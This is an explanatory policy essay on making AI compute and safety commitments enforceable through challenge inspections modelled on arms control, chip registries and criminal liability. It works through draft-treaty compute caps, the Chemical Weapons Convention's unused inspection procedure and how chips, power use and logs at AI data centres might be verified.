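# Enforcing AI compute and development commitments through challenge inspections, chip tracing and criminal liability

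## What would make an AI safety commitment enforceable?

Governments and AI companies have promised limits on how artificial intelligence is developed and where the hardware for it may go. Some promises concern compute, the amount of calculation used to build and run an AI system, and AI chips, the specialised processors (such as Nvidia's H100) that do the calculating. Others concern the developer's conduct, such as which tests it runs before a release, what safeguards it maintains and when it would stop. Most of these promises include no way to check compliance and no penalty for breaking them.

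Three tools might change that. A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to a named site because a party suspects a breach. Chip tracing records each chip's manufacture, sales, location and disposal. Criminal liability exposes people and companies to prosecution. Inspections and tracing help verify whether a party is keeping a rule, and prosecution helps enforce the rule by stopping or penalizing breaches.

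A government can limit compute by capping the size of a training run (the process that sets an AI model's internal parameters), requiring owners to keep their chips in monitored facilities, or forbidding chip sales to certain countries. These limits all apply to things that can be counted, either chips or calculations. But a promise to test a model properly, or to pause when safeguards are inadequate, depends on a judgement that developers currently usually make about themselves.

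### The present promises

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, once pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This makes commercial sense, since a company that pauses alone mostly loses ground to its rivals. But Anthropic had written the pledge itself and needed no one else's consent to withdraw it.

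President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It describes four layers of control: internal monitoring of models for dangers such as hacking and biological or chemical threats, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) notes that a company that ignores it faces no stated consequence.

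The accord is hard to enforce partly because of its wording. A former negotiator for CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investment for security risks, compared it with the committee's agreements with companies, which by law must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The accord's signatories state what they "believe" each company "should" do. The negotiator argues in Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that any government lawyer would strike both words, because nobody could ever show such statements to be false. The word "will" appears only where the companies agree to meet regularly about standards.

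That reading may be a little too harsh. The long quotation in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) includes a firmer sentence about the controls and audits: "each of our companies are committed to doing this". Such a public statement can have legal effects. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) warns signatories that regulators or private parties could sue over unfair or deceptive practices, and that the Securities and Exchange Commission could act if a public company's departure from its commitment amounted to a material misrepresentation. But the company would be liable for misleading people about a safeguard, not for lacking one, and could probably escape most of that liability by announcing in good time that it was dropping the commitment.

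Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, observed that the accord closely echoes the voluntary pledges President Biden obtained from many of the same firms in July 2023. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 pledges, told Sanger that the administration already knew they would not be enough alone, which was why Biden followed them with an executive order. Trump later overrode the order. The case for voluntary rules is that they can be adopted quickly, while legislation lags behind the technology. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (2026) accepts voluntary rules for this reason but warns that treating them as permanent would leave a decade of commitments without enforceable accountability.

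### Five parts of an enforceable obligation

An obligation that somebody can enforce needs:

- a measurable rule, so that two people with the same facts would agree on whether a party had broken it;
- a named duty-holder, the person, company or state that must answer for a breach;
- a way to find out, which does not depend on the duty-holder's own word;
- a procedure for deciding that a breach occurred, including who decides and on what evidence;
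- a consequence that costs more than the breach was worth.

The accord does best on the second. It has six corporate signatories, and a board committee within each company would receive the reports. But Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and AMD's, Lisa Su, attended the White House meeting and did not sign. The rule is that controls should be "robust", but according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, there is no single method for testing them and the government has appointed no common auditor. External auditors could find out whether companies comply, though much depends on who chooses the auditors and what they may see. There is no arrangement yet for making the decision. Trump said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but did not specify how it would operate.

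Academic proposals tend to have the opposite weakness. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) survey eight proposals for verifying or enforcing international AI agreements. They divide such an agreement into rules, an institution that settles disputes and penalises violations, and technical mechanisms for checking compliance. They analyse only the mechanisms, stopping at detection, and acknowledge that they do not specify what response should follow or what would make it a deterrent. Without a response, even a perfect detection system would leave a violator embarrassed but free to continue.

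### Compute as a measurable rule

Compute quantifies the first of the five parts. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on the kind of numbers computers use for fractions. The compute used in a training run is the total number of FLOP, and chip speed is measured in FLOP per second. Because chips differ, analysts convert any stock of them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same computing power. One H100 performs 989 trillion FLOP per second when it works with 16-bit numbers. A compute threshold is the amount of compute above which a rule applies, whether the rule is monitoring, a licence or a ban.

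The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It was written by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. The draft proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Smaller runs would need neither. Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

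Much of the drafting goes into closing loopholes that a word like "robust" does not address. A developer could lower its operation count by calculating with less precise numbers, so the draft counts either the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. A developer could also train an existing model further, so the draft sets a separate cap of 10²³ FLOP for that. Or it could spread a cluster over several buildings, so the draft treats chips as one cluster if the links between machines exceed 25 gigabits per second in total, or if the chips work together on the same task.

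Three other proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's survey also set caps: *Building the Pause Button* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre, all from 2025. The table gives the figures as Koopmanschap and Barten list them. The last column is calculated from those figures, using assumptions explained below.

| Proposal | Training prohibited above (FLOP) | Licence or monitoring above (FLOP) | H100s needed to reach the prohibition in 30 days |
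|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 10²² | about 780 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | none listed | about 7,800 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | about 780,000 |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | about 780,000 |

How long a given number of chips would take to reach a compute cap depends on each chip's speed and its utilisation, the share of that speed achieved in training. An H100 has a speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second. At 50 per cent utilisation, which Scher and colleagues assume in their cost estimates for a newer chip, it contributes about 4.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Reaching the strictest cap, 10²⁴ FLOP, would therefore take roughly two billion chip-seconds, or 23,400 chip-days. A thousand H100s would reach it in a little over 23 days, or in about 47 days at 25 per cent utilisation.

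Scher and colleagues intend the 16-chip limit to make an illegal run on unmonitored hardware infeasibly slow. By the same arithmetic, the limit works for the main cap, which 16 H100s would need about four years to reach. It works less well for their cap on further training of existing models, because 16 H100s could reach 10²³ FLOP in 146 days, a delay that a patient violator might well accept.

Two of the proposals also cap computing speed, which may be the more enforceable kind of limit. *A Narrow Path* sets a ceiling of 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, or roughly 10,000 H100s at full speed. At 50 per cent utilisation, a cluster of that size would take more than six years to reach the proposal's training cap, so an inspector could check compliance almost entirely by counting chips. Aguirre's ceiling is ten times higher, and a cluster at that limit could reach the same training cap in about 230 days,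 so inspectors would also have to monitor the workload.

A compute cap that everyone can measure may still be set at the wrong level. The four caps differ by a factor of a thousand. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous capabilities, so they choose a low cap, below the training compute of models that are already public, such as DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP). The right level also changes as algorithms improve. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the gap between the lowest and highest caps equals a little over six years of progress. A low cap leaves more margin for error, but it also puts far more actors in a position to violate it, which makes enforcement more expensive. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research on algorithms, partly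 to keep their threshold from becoming outdated, but a ban on research is much harder to express as a number.

### What the three tools supply

Lawmakers or treaty negotiators have to write a rule before inspections, chip tracing or criminal liability can enforce it, and they have mostly not turned promises about testing and safeguards into measurable rules. Suppose, though, that the 10²⁴ cap were law and a company put 1,000 H100s into a building and trained a model there for a month.

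A declared site is a facility that its operator has reported to the inspecting body, so inspectors can arrive with a list of equipment and compare it with what they find. An undeclared site is one that the operator has kept secret. Koopmanschap and Barten write that if nobody can find the undeclared sites, the regime covers only the compute that its members choose to show.

Chip tracing would identify who is responsible for the chips and help detect a breach. Its database, the chip registry, would record who last took delivery of the 1,000 chips and where they should be. If the chips were not there, that person would have to explain why. The registry would not show what the chips had computed, and it would omit chips sold before it was set up unless their owners reported them. Seven of the eight proposals in the survey include a registry of chip locations.

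A challenge inspection would supply the remaining evidence of whether a commitment was being kept, if someone knew the site's address. Inspectors could count the chips, examine the machines' records and question the staff. They would need a right of entry, and their report would not by itself settle whether the company had broken the law. Six of the eight proposals include such inspections. *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*, which have the highest caps, do not.

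Criminal law would supply a consequence and a procedure that courts already use. It would also make it more important to settle who holds the duty, because a prosecutor has to charge a particular person or company. But the prosecutor would need evidence, which in this example would come from the registry and the inspectors, and most crimes also require proof of a guilty state of mind. The draft by Scher and colleagues avoids that difficulty between states by presuming that any unauthorised development that breaks its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. A defendant facing prison could reasonably expect the prosecution to prove more than a breach of the limits. If the building belonged to a government, its own prosecutors would be unlikely to bring the case.

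## How do challenge inspections work in arms control, and why has the strongest kind gone unused?

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, contains the strongest right of challenge inspection that governments have agreed to. The treaty bans chemical weapons and has 193 member states. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) routinely visit the plants and stores that members have declared. The negotiators added challenge inspections because a government making nerve gas would presumably not declare the factory.

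Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, lets any member demand an inspection of any place under another member's control, declared or not. Part X of the Verification Annex, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, contains most of the timetable for these inspections.

### From the request to the report

The requesting state writes to the Director-General, who heads the OPCW's staff, and to the Executive Council, the 41 member states that supervise the organisation. It identifies the accused state, the airport or other point of entry, the size and type of the site, the rule it suspects that state of breaking and the information behind the suspicion. The treaty sets no standard of proof. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) reports on a workshop where 28 officials, inspectors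 and scholars worked through a fictional case. The participants read the treaty as requiring only a "concern" and thought the requesting state could keep its sources secret.

The Director-General must tell the accused state which site is in question at least 12 hours before the inspectors are due at the point of entry. The Council has 12 hours after receiving the request to stop the inspection. To do so, three quarters of all its members, or 31, must vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the requester nor the accused may vote. Because the threshold counts all members and not just those present, a delegate who abstains, stays away or is still waiting for instructions helps the inspection go ahead.

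The inspectors are OPCW staff, and none may be a national of the requesting or accused state. The requesting state may also send an observer. The accused state can refuse the observer, but the final report must record the refusal. Refusing or restricting an observer can backfire. In a British rehearsal, the hosts confined an over-inquisitive observer to a small room, and the observer called a press conference and accused them of hiding essential information.

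Inspectors can arrive on 12 hours' notice, but it can take them days to get from the airport to the building. The requester draws a perimeter around the site. If the accused state accepts this perimeter, it must bring the inspectors there within 36 hours of their arrival in the country. If the state objects, it can propose a larger perimeter that contains the first, bring the inspectors to that one within the same 36 hours, and negotiate with them for up to 72 hours more. If they still disagree, the larger perimeter becomes final. In every case, the state must give access inside the original perimeter within 108 hours of the inspectors' arrival.

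So a state that received the minimum notice and used every hour would have five days between learning the location and letting inspectors in. At a declared chemical plant, the equivalent is about 39 hours: 12 hours' notice, 24 hours to reach the perimeter and a briefing of up to three hours. States therefore get the most time to clean up undeclared sites, which were the main reason negotiators wanted challenge inspections. According to Tucker, the US Defense Department regarded the 108 hours as an absolute right, though others disputed this.

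Monitoring the exits is supposed to make the delay tolerable. Within 12 hours of the inspectors' landing, the accused state must start recording the vehicles that leave, though the OPCW considered this self-policing worthless. The inspectors take over once they reach the perimeter, and they may inspect departing vehicles, but not people or private cars. When the shift changed during a rehearsal at a chemical plant, dozens of vehicles left at once, and the inspectors concentrated on tankers and on lorries carrying drums. This is a sensible way to look for tonnes of chemicals, but it would miss a folder of documents or a hard drive.

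Once inside, the team has 84 consecutive hours unless the accused state agrees to more. The workshop therefore expected inspectors to work in shifts, interviewing staff and checking purchase orders, logbooks and overtime sheets. They could analyse perhaps five to seven samples on site.

A preliminary report is due within 72 hours of the team's return, a draft final report goes to the accused state within 20 days of the inspection, and the final version follows within 30. The final report must cover what the inspectors found and how much access and cooperation they received. The Executive Council then considers whether the state broke the treaty and whether the requester abused its right to request an inspection. A requester that abused this right may have to pay some of the costs.

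### Managed access

The accused state must let inspectors into the site, but it need not show them everything. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's rules on managed access, it may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers, restrict laboratory analysis to the presence or absence of listed chemicals, or in exceptional cases let only one inspector into an area. Logging off computers would withhold more from inspectors in a data centre than in a chemical plant. In return, the state must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has hidden is unrelated to the suspicion, for example by lifting part of a cover or letting inspectors look into a room from the doorway. It may protect national security, but it may not use that as a pretext for hiding a violation.

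One technique is random selection. In the fictional case, the host offered access to five of a laboratory's 15 rooms, chosen at random. If one room held the illicit work, the inspectors would have had a one-in-three chance of entering it. If three did, the chance of entering at least one would have been about 74 per cent. Random selection therefore works much better for a row of identical bunkers than for a research laboratory, because a violation would probably fill several bunkers. Several participants in Tucker's workshop wanted the inspectors to walk through the whole building with the doors open and then pick their five rooms.

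Protecting secrets during chemical analysis caused similar problems. The OPCW required software that hid part of each result. At its strictest setting, the software reported only whether one of the most tightly controlled chemicals was present. The chemist could not see how good the match was or whether the machine was working. The software would also miss a new agent that was not on any list. The workshop preferred to let the inspectors see full results and run the analysis in front of the host.

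British officials who rehearsed these inspections at government sites came away fairly confident. John Walker of the Foreign Office told the workshop that no building was so sensitive that the host could not offer some form of access. That is encouraging for an innocent state that wants to clear its name, but a guilty one can use the same techniques to find respectable-sounding reasons for refusing access. Workshop participants thought that managed access offered the inspectors few if any benefits.

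The Chemical Weapons Convention gives an accused state no right to refuse a challenge inspection, but the United States has given itself one. Section 307 of the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 allows the President to deny a request to inspect any American facility if he determines that the inspection may threaten national security interests. American law also requires a separate criminal warrant for each site owner who refuses entry. The warrant rule has some basis in the treaty, which takes account of constitutional limits on searches, but the President's power to refuse has none. Any other government that wanted to keep inspectors out could cite that power as a precedent.

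### Why has nobody asked?

No state has ever requested a challenge inspection. The OPCW's Director-General confirmed this in the July 2025 *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection*. States have also never requested the related procedure for investigating alleged use of chemical weapons.

States have often accused each other of violating the treaty. By 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran, and Cuba had accused the United States over its base at Guantanamo Bay. In April 2018 a US-led coalition bombed sites in Syria a week after a chemical attack on the town of Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have asked for an inspection instead.

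A government that demands an inspection may face one in retaliation, which Tucker lists among the considerations that hold states back. This risk should matter most to countries with many secret military sites, such as the United States and Russia. The voting rule makes it worse, because blocking a spiteful request takes the same 31 votes as blocking an honest one. But any of the 193 members may request an inspection, and most have far fewer secrets to protect, so the risk of a retaliatory inspection can hardly explain why none of them has made a request.

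States may avoid requesting challenge inspections because they fear a clean result. The workshop's participants thought a violator would almost certainly keep inspectors out of a building full of chemical shells, because refusing would do it less harm than being caught. A justified request would therefore most likely lead to an argument about access or turn up some suggestive anomalies, and the accused state could present either as vindication. The requester also has to give inspectors fairly precise information about where to look, which may expose its intelligence sources. Disuse adds to the pressure, because the first inspection after years without one would attract enormous attention and people would expect it to prove something. The participants thought one or two inspections a year would be healthy. This explanation seems to fit the evidence best, since it applies to large and small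 states alike and grows stronger with every year of disuse.

Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari write in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that challenge inspections go unused when the violator has a great-power patron. They mention this only in passing and give no cases. To block an inspection, the patron would have to persuade 30 other Council members to join it. But it could still protect the violator afterwards, when governments decide how to respond to the report, and a government that expects this may decide not to request an inspection. This explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence for it.

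The OPCW has used softer procedures than challenge inspections, sending special missions to Syria, Iraq, Ukraine, Malaysia, Germany and the United Kingdom. Such missions work well when the host wants them, as Britain and Germany did after the poisonings of Sergei Skripal and Alexei Navalny. Ukraine likewise has evidence of alleged Russian attacks on its own territory. In July 2025 it asked the OPCW's Executive Council to set up an investigation, according to a Reuters report reprinted by IDSA (2025), an Indian defence institute. Inspecting a factory in Russia would instead check for prohibited activity at that site.

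Sudan is a better test because the country that would host the inspection is also the one accused. The United States concluded that the Sudanese army used chemical weapons in 2024. In July 2026 it told the Executive Council that inspectors should have immediate and unrestricted access, according to The National's *US demands immediate inspections of Sudan's chemical weapons and warns of consequences* (2026). It backed the demand with sanctions.

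By November several members had asked Sudan for clarification under Article IX, and the Director-General was disappointed by how little detail she had received, according to The Leader's *No Seat in The Hague* (2026). In the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, Britain called on Sudan to complete a national investigation. The United States had already rejected Sudan's own committee as no substitute for international verification.

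Clarification is slow. The accused state has up to 10 days to answer. If the answer is inadequate, the requester can ask for more, experts can examine the available information, and after 60 days the requester can seek a special conference of all members. None of these steps gives inspectors a right to enter the country. The Leader reports that the Washington Post, which investigated the Sudanese allegations, noted that establishing whether a weapons programme existed would require access to sites, witnesses and physical evidence. A challenge inspection is meant to provide this access, yet none of these accounts mentions a request for one. The danger of sending inspectors into a civil war is a fair reason to hesitate, but in this case clarification has so far delayed an inspection without providing the access it would give.

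The OPCW still trains for challenge inspections, but many members have neglected preparations that the treaty requires. By May 2025, 51 members had not designated a point of entry, 107 had supplied no information on radio frequencies, and 20 had given no usable answer about visas. The OPCW warned that such gaps could seriously delay a response, and the procedure's notice period is only 12 hours.

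### Inspections with other triggers

Other arms-control treaties trigger inspections differently. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, can ask for a special inspection when a state's information is inadequate. Its Additional Protocol, a 1997 model agreement that many states have adopted, gives it wider access at short notice. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 provides for inspections after a suspected nuclear explosion. New START, the US-Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, gave each side a yearly quota of inspections.

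| Inspection | What starts it | Notice | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical challenge inspection | A member's request, unless 31 of 41 Council members stop it | At least 12 hours | No requests by July 2025 |
| IAEA special inspection | The agency's request, after consulting the state | No fixed period | North Korea refused one in 1993 |
| Access under the Additional Protocol | The agency's decision | 24 hours, or 2 hours at a site inspectors are already visiting | In regular use |
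| Test-ban on-site inspection | A member's request, if 30 of 51 Council members approve within 96 hours | The accused state knows of the request before the vote | None, as the treaty is not in force |
| New START inspection | Either side's choice, up to 18 a year | At least 32 hours, with the base named after arrival | 328 before Russia suspended the treaty in 2023 |

The North Korean case shows what happens when an international agency makes the accusation. North Korea had declared a small amount of separated plutonium in 1992, but the IAEA's samples suggested that it had separated more, and on more occasions. American satellite photographs showed two undeclared sites that appeared to store nuclear waste. In February 1993 the agency's head, Hans Blix, requested a special inspection of both, and its governing board backed him. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave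 the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The board referred the matter to the UN Security Council. A 1994 deal with the United States postponed the question of access, and the special inspection never took place.

The agency made the request itself, using its own physical evidence, so no government had to risk a retaliatory inspection. But the request could still be refused, and the inspectors did not see the waste. The demand had some value because it brought the dispute into the open.

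The Additional Protocol makes access less confrontational by making it ordinary. The agency can visit many places to check that a state's declarations are complete, without accusing the state of a violation. A determined state can still obstruct access. Iran kept inspectors out of two locations for months in 2020 before admitting them, and it stopped applying the protocol the following year.

The test-ban treaty makes a challenge inspection harder to start than the chemical treaty does. An evenly divided Council would block a test-ban inspection but not a chemical one. Members that abstain to avoid taking sides also help the accused state under the test-ban treaty, whereas they help the requester under the chemical treaty.

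New START had the best record of use, probably because neither side had to suspect a violation before inspecting. Each was entitled to ten visits a year to bases with deployed missiles or bombers and eight to other facilities, so an inspection carried no insult. The system still depended on both governments remaining willing. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and did not resume before the treaty expired in February 2026.

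### Who inspects, and how often?

The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University maintains a database of arms-control agreements from 1959 to 2015. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, in *Who Watches?*, used it to examine 99 verification mechanisms in 31 agreements. (Andersson Sundén and colleagues count 33 agreements in the same data.)

The parties inspect each other in 58 of the 61 mechanisms in two-party treaties. Of the 38 mechanisms in treaties with more parties, the parties inspect each other in 53 per cent, a body created by the treaty inspects in 26 per cent, and an existing outside body inspects in 21 per cent. These two kinds of body inspect in only about a fifth of all the mechanisms, but in nine of the 13 challenge verifications.

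Chennery and colleagues conclude that the credibility of an institution matters in adversarial cases. Neutral inspectors probably do help, because an accused state finds it harder to dismiss their findings as politics. But the data cover only what negotiators wrote into treaties, so an unused right of inspection counts as much as one in constant use. The pattern may also reflect the size of the treaties, since two states can manage with mutual visits but 193 could not easily coordinate them. The figures are a good guide to who would inspect under a large AI agreement, but they are weak evidence of whether any state would request an inspection.

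Negotiators can use a quota to allow inspections without accusations, but they then have to agree on a number. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so some events would need an on-site inspection. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Daley (2026) writes in *Proving the Negative* that neither figure came from a technical expert. Each government was judging how much uncertainty it could accept, and inspections also created opportunities for espionage.

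A hypothetical example shows what the two sides were arguing about. Suppose that 70 ambiguous events occurred in a year, five of them were secret tests, and inspectors chose which events to visit at random. Seven inspections would have about a 42 per cent chance of reaching at least one test, and three would have about a 20 per cent chance. Better seismology would improve both figures by shortening the list of ambiguous events, but the two sides would still have to judge whether a 20 per cent chance was enough to deter cheating and whether a 42 per cent chance was worth four more visits by foreign inspectors.

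The two governments also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, and they never settled their differences. The treaty they signed later that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground tests, the only kind that had required the inspections.

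## What would a challenge inspection of an AI data centre involve?

Challenge inspections of AI data centres so far exist only as proposals. Article X of the model treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* sets out one procedure, and the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues describes its own in much the same words, many of them identical. Andersson Sundén and colleagues, at Uppsala's Alva Myrdal Centre, propose that unusual computing activity should trigger inspections automatically.

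| Design | What starts an inspection | Who decides | Time to access | Scope | Protection of secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Article X* | Credible information from a member, a whistleblower or the treaty agency's analysts | A majority of the Executive Council | 24 hours | Any suspected site, up to 20 inspections per country per year | Inspectors pass on only what bears on the treaty |
| Scher and colleagues | The same | Every member of the Executive Council, at first the United States and China | 24 hours | The same | The same, and inspectors of training runs may not remove data or storage devices |
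| Andersson Sundén and colleagues | A compute anomaly, a member's request or a routine visit | Nobody, if an anomaly is the trigger | Not set | Anomalous sites and the largest facilities | Not set |

The 24-hour limit is much shorter than the five days a state can take under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Officials may also search people leaving the site during the wait, so they could find a hard drive that chemical inspectors would miss. But an operator could still erase files, or send them abroad over the network, without anyone leaving the building.

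The consensus rule is a serious weakness. China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory, whereas under the chemical treaty the accused state does not get a vote. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by letting both countries run their own verification efforts and giving them everything their proposed treaty's technical body learns. They may also be right that neither power would sign anything stronger. Still, the rule removes the right to demand entry in the two countries that do most frontier AI development. A majority vote would be better, provided enough Council members were neither the accused state nor its allies.

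Under both texts, inspectors also need the approval of the inspected country and the requesting country. The agency would keep lists of acceptable inspectors, which should prevent most delays, but neither text specifies what happens if a country accepts nobody.

### Automatic triggers

Andersson Sundén and colleagues want inspections to start without an accusation. A global network would monitor power-grid data, chip exports, patterns of cloud use and any readings that operators volunteered, and an anomaly would trigger an inspection. This addresses the main problem with the chemical weapons treaty, which is that governments are reluctant to request inspections. A government would also find it harder to portray an automatic inspection as a hostile act.

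Somebody would still have to decide what counts as an anomaly, and the proposal gives no thresholds. If the network watched 500 sites in one country and wrongly flagged each innocent site in 1 per cent of months, it would produce 60 false alarms a year, three times the quota of 20 inspections in the two draft treaties. A less sensitive setting would reduce the false alarms but miss more violations. Negotiators could easily end up haggling over that setting, as Khrushchev and Washington did over whether to allow three inspections or seven.

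An alarm should probably start a graduated response. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that inspectors could respond to ambiguous evidence by asking for clarification, investigating a narrow point, demanding more intrusive checks or calling for a temporary pause in computing. A request for clarification would presumably resolve most false alarms, so inspectors could save their visits for the remaining alarms.

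### Counting the chips

Inspectors visiting a declared site would bring a register of its chips. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the register lists the chips' type, number, location and serial numbers and how they are connected, and each country updates it at least every 90 days. Moving chips requires 14 days' notice and approval. Broken chips stay on the register until the technical body certifies that they have been destroyed, so an operator cannot explain missing chips by saying it threw them away.

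The inspectors would then go to a rack, find the machine and compare its serial number with the register. This check is possible today and would show whether the declared hardware was present, but a serial number on a label does not prove there is a working chip behind it. Servers staged for the visit could fool a casual count, as US prosecutors allege they did in the Super Micro smuggling case. Inspectors could guard against this by testing some chips against a reference chip of the same model. To check for hidden rooms, they could compare the building with its plans, ideally during construction, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants.

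Inspectors would not need to examine every chip. Suppose a hall has N declared chips, K of them are missing, and inspectors check n entries chosen at random from the register, never checking the same one twice. The chance of finding at least one gap is:

1 − [(N − K)/N] × [(N − K − 1)/(N − 1)] × … × [(N − K − n + 1)/(N − n + 1)]

Each fraction is the chance that the next check finds a chip in place, given that all the earlier checks did. With 10,000 declared chips and 100 missing, the first fraction is 9,900/10,000 and the second is 9,899/9,999. After 294 checks the product falls just below 0.05, so the inspectors have a 95 per cent chance of finding that at least one chip is missing.

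The number of checks needed depends heavily on how few missing chips inspectors must be able to detect. If 1,000 chips were missing, 29 checks would be enough. But Scher and colleagues propose a 16-chip limit, under which the smallest theft that could supply an illegal cluster of H100s would be 17 chips. Detecting that theft with the same confidence would take about 1,615 checks, which is a lot of work for one visit but far less than counting every chip in the hall.

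The calculation assumes that:

- the operator does not know in advance which chips the inspectors will choose;
- nobody can move a chip from an unchecked rack to a checked one during the count;
- every check correctly establishes whether the declared chip is there;
- the operator has not borrowed chips from another site for the day.

The inspectors must also spread their choices over the whole hall. Checking 294 chips in adjoining racks would be a much weaker test, because anyone diverting chips would probably take whole servers. If the sample is clean, the inspectors can conclude that they would probably have noticed 100 missing chips, but not that the hall is 95 per cent likely to be complete.

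### Reading the meters and the logs

Counting shows what the hall could do. To learn what it did, inspectors would look first at its electricity use. Baker and colleagues, whose study is a working paper from the research institute RAND, call this compute accounting. The inspectors estimate how much computing the chips did and check whether the operator's declared jobs add up to roughly that amount. One method multiplies the power the chips drew at each moment by the number of operations they performed per unit of energy, and adds up the results:

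total operations = ∫ power(t) × operations per unit of energy(t) dt

Electricity meters already measure power well. Working out how many operations the chips perform per unit of energy is much harder and still a research problem, because the figure changes with the type of calculation, the precision of the numbers, the temperature and the age of the chips.

Another method is to compare the hours for which the chips were active with the hours the declared work would have taken. Suppose 10,000 H100s ran for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours, and the operator can show that they performed 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP of declared work. At 40 per cent utilisation, that work would account for about 4.2 million chip-hours. The other 3 million would be enough for a secret training run four times the 10²⁴ FLOP cap. But at 25 per cent utilisation, the same work would account for 6.7 million chip-hours, leaving only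 about 0.5 million unexplained.

According to Baker and colleagues, utilisation ranges from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the job and the hardware. An honest but inefficient operator could therefore look much like a cheat. At 40 per cent utilisation, the hall in this example performs about 10²⁵ FLOP a month, so a 10 per cent error could hide a run that reached the strictest cap. The same error would matter far less for a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, which the whole hall would need about eight years to reach.

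Network records would help inspectors distinguish training from inference (running an existing model), because training requires chips to exchange much more data. Scher and colleagues suggest connecting the chips in inference halls with cables too slow for training, which inspectors could check with current technology. But inspectors could not tell from the volume of traffic or the power draw which model was running or whether it had passed its safety tests. Recording samples of the data passing between individual chips would show more, but Baker and colleagues expect complete coverage to require redesigned hardware around the chips.

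The operator's usage logs can show which customer ran which job, when, and on which chips, and inspectors could compare them with the power records. But the operator controls the logs and has 24 hours to edit them.

In principle, the chips could sign their own records so that nobody could alter them later, and a limited version of this technology exists. But Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough. Individual researchers on small budgets have repeatedly broken leading companies' hardware security, and Intel reported that 55 vulnerabilities were found in its own and AMD's security technologies in 2024.

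Inspectors would also want to interview staff, which requires no new hardware. The published credits list 287 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 (not counting Microsoft's staff), 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. Groups of that size would struggle to keep a false story consistent across separate interviews. But a government could use a much smaller, carefully vetted group, and Baker and colleagues expect automation to reduce the number of people needed to commit a violation.

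### Rerunning the work

A developer can save copies of a model at intervals during training. Inspectors could pick two successive copies at random, rerun the training from the earlier one with the declared data and code, and check whether the result matches the later one. A match would be good evidence that the declared training produced the change between the two copies. Inspectors would still need the compute accounting to check whether the chips had done any other work.

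Researchers have demonstrated partial reruns but have not made them reliable against a determined cheat. The cheat could hide a precomputed answer in the training data for the code to load. Baker and colleagues suggest checking that the code has the normal structure of a training program, which would make this trick harder.

Honest reruns can also give slightly different results, because adding the same numbers in a different order changes the rounding. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* points to Verde, a system that controls the order of operations and gets identical results from several kinds of Nvidia chip. This should at least make innocent mismatches rarer.

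### Checking for tampering

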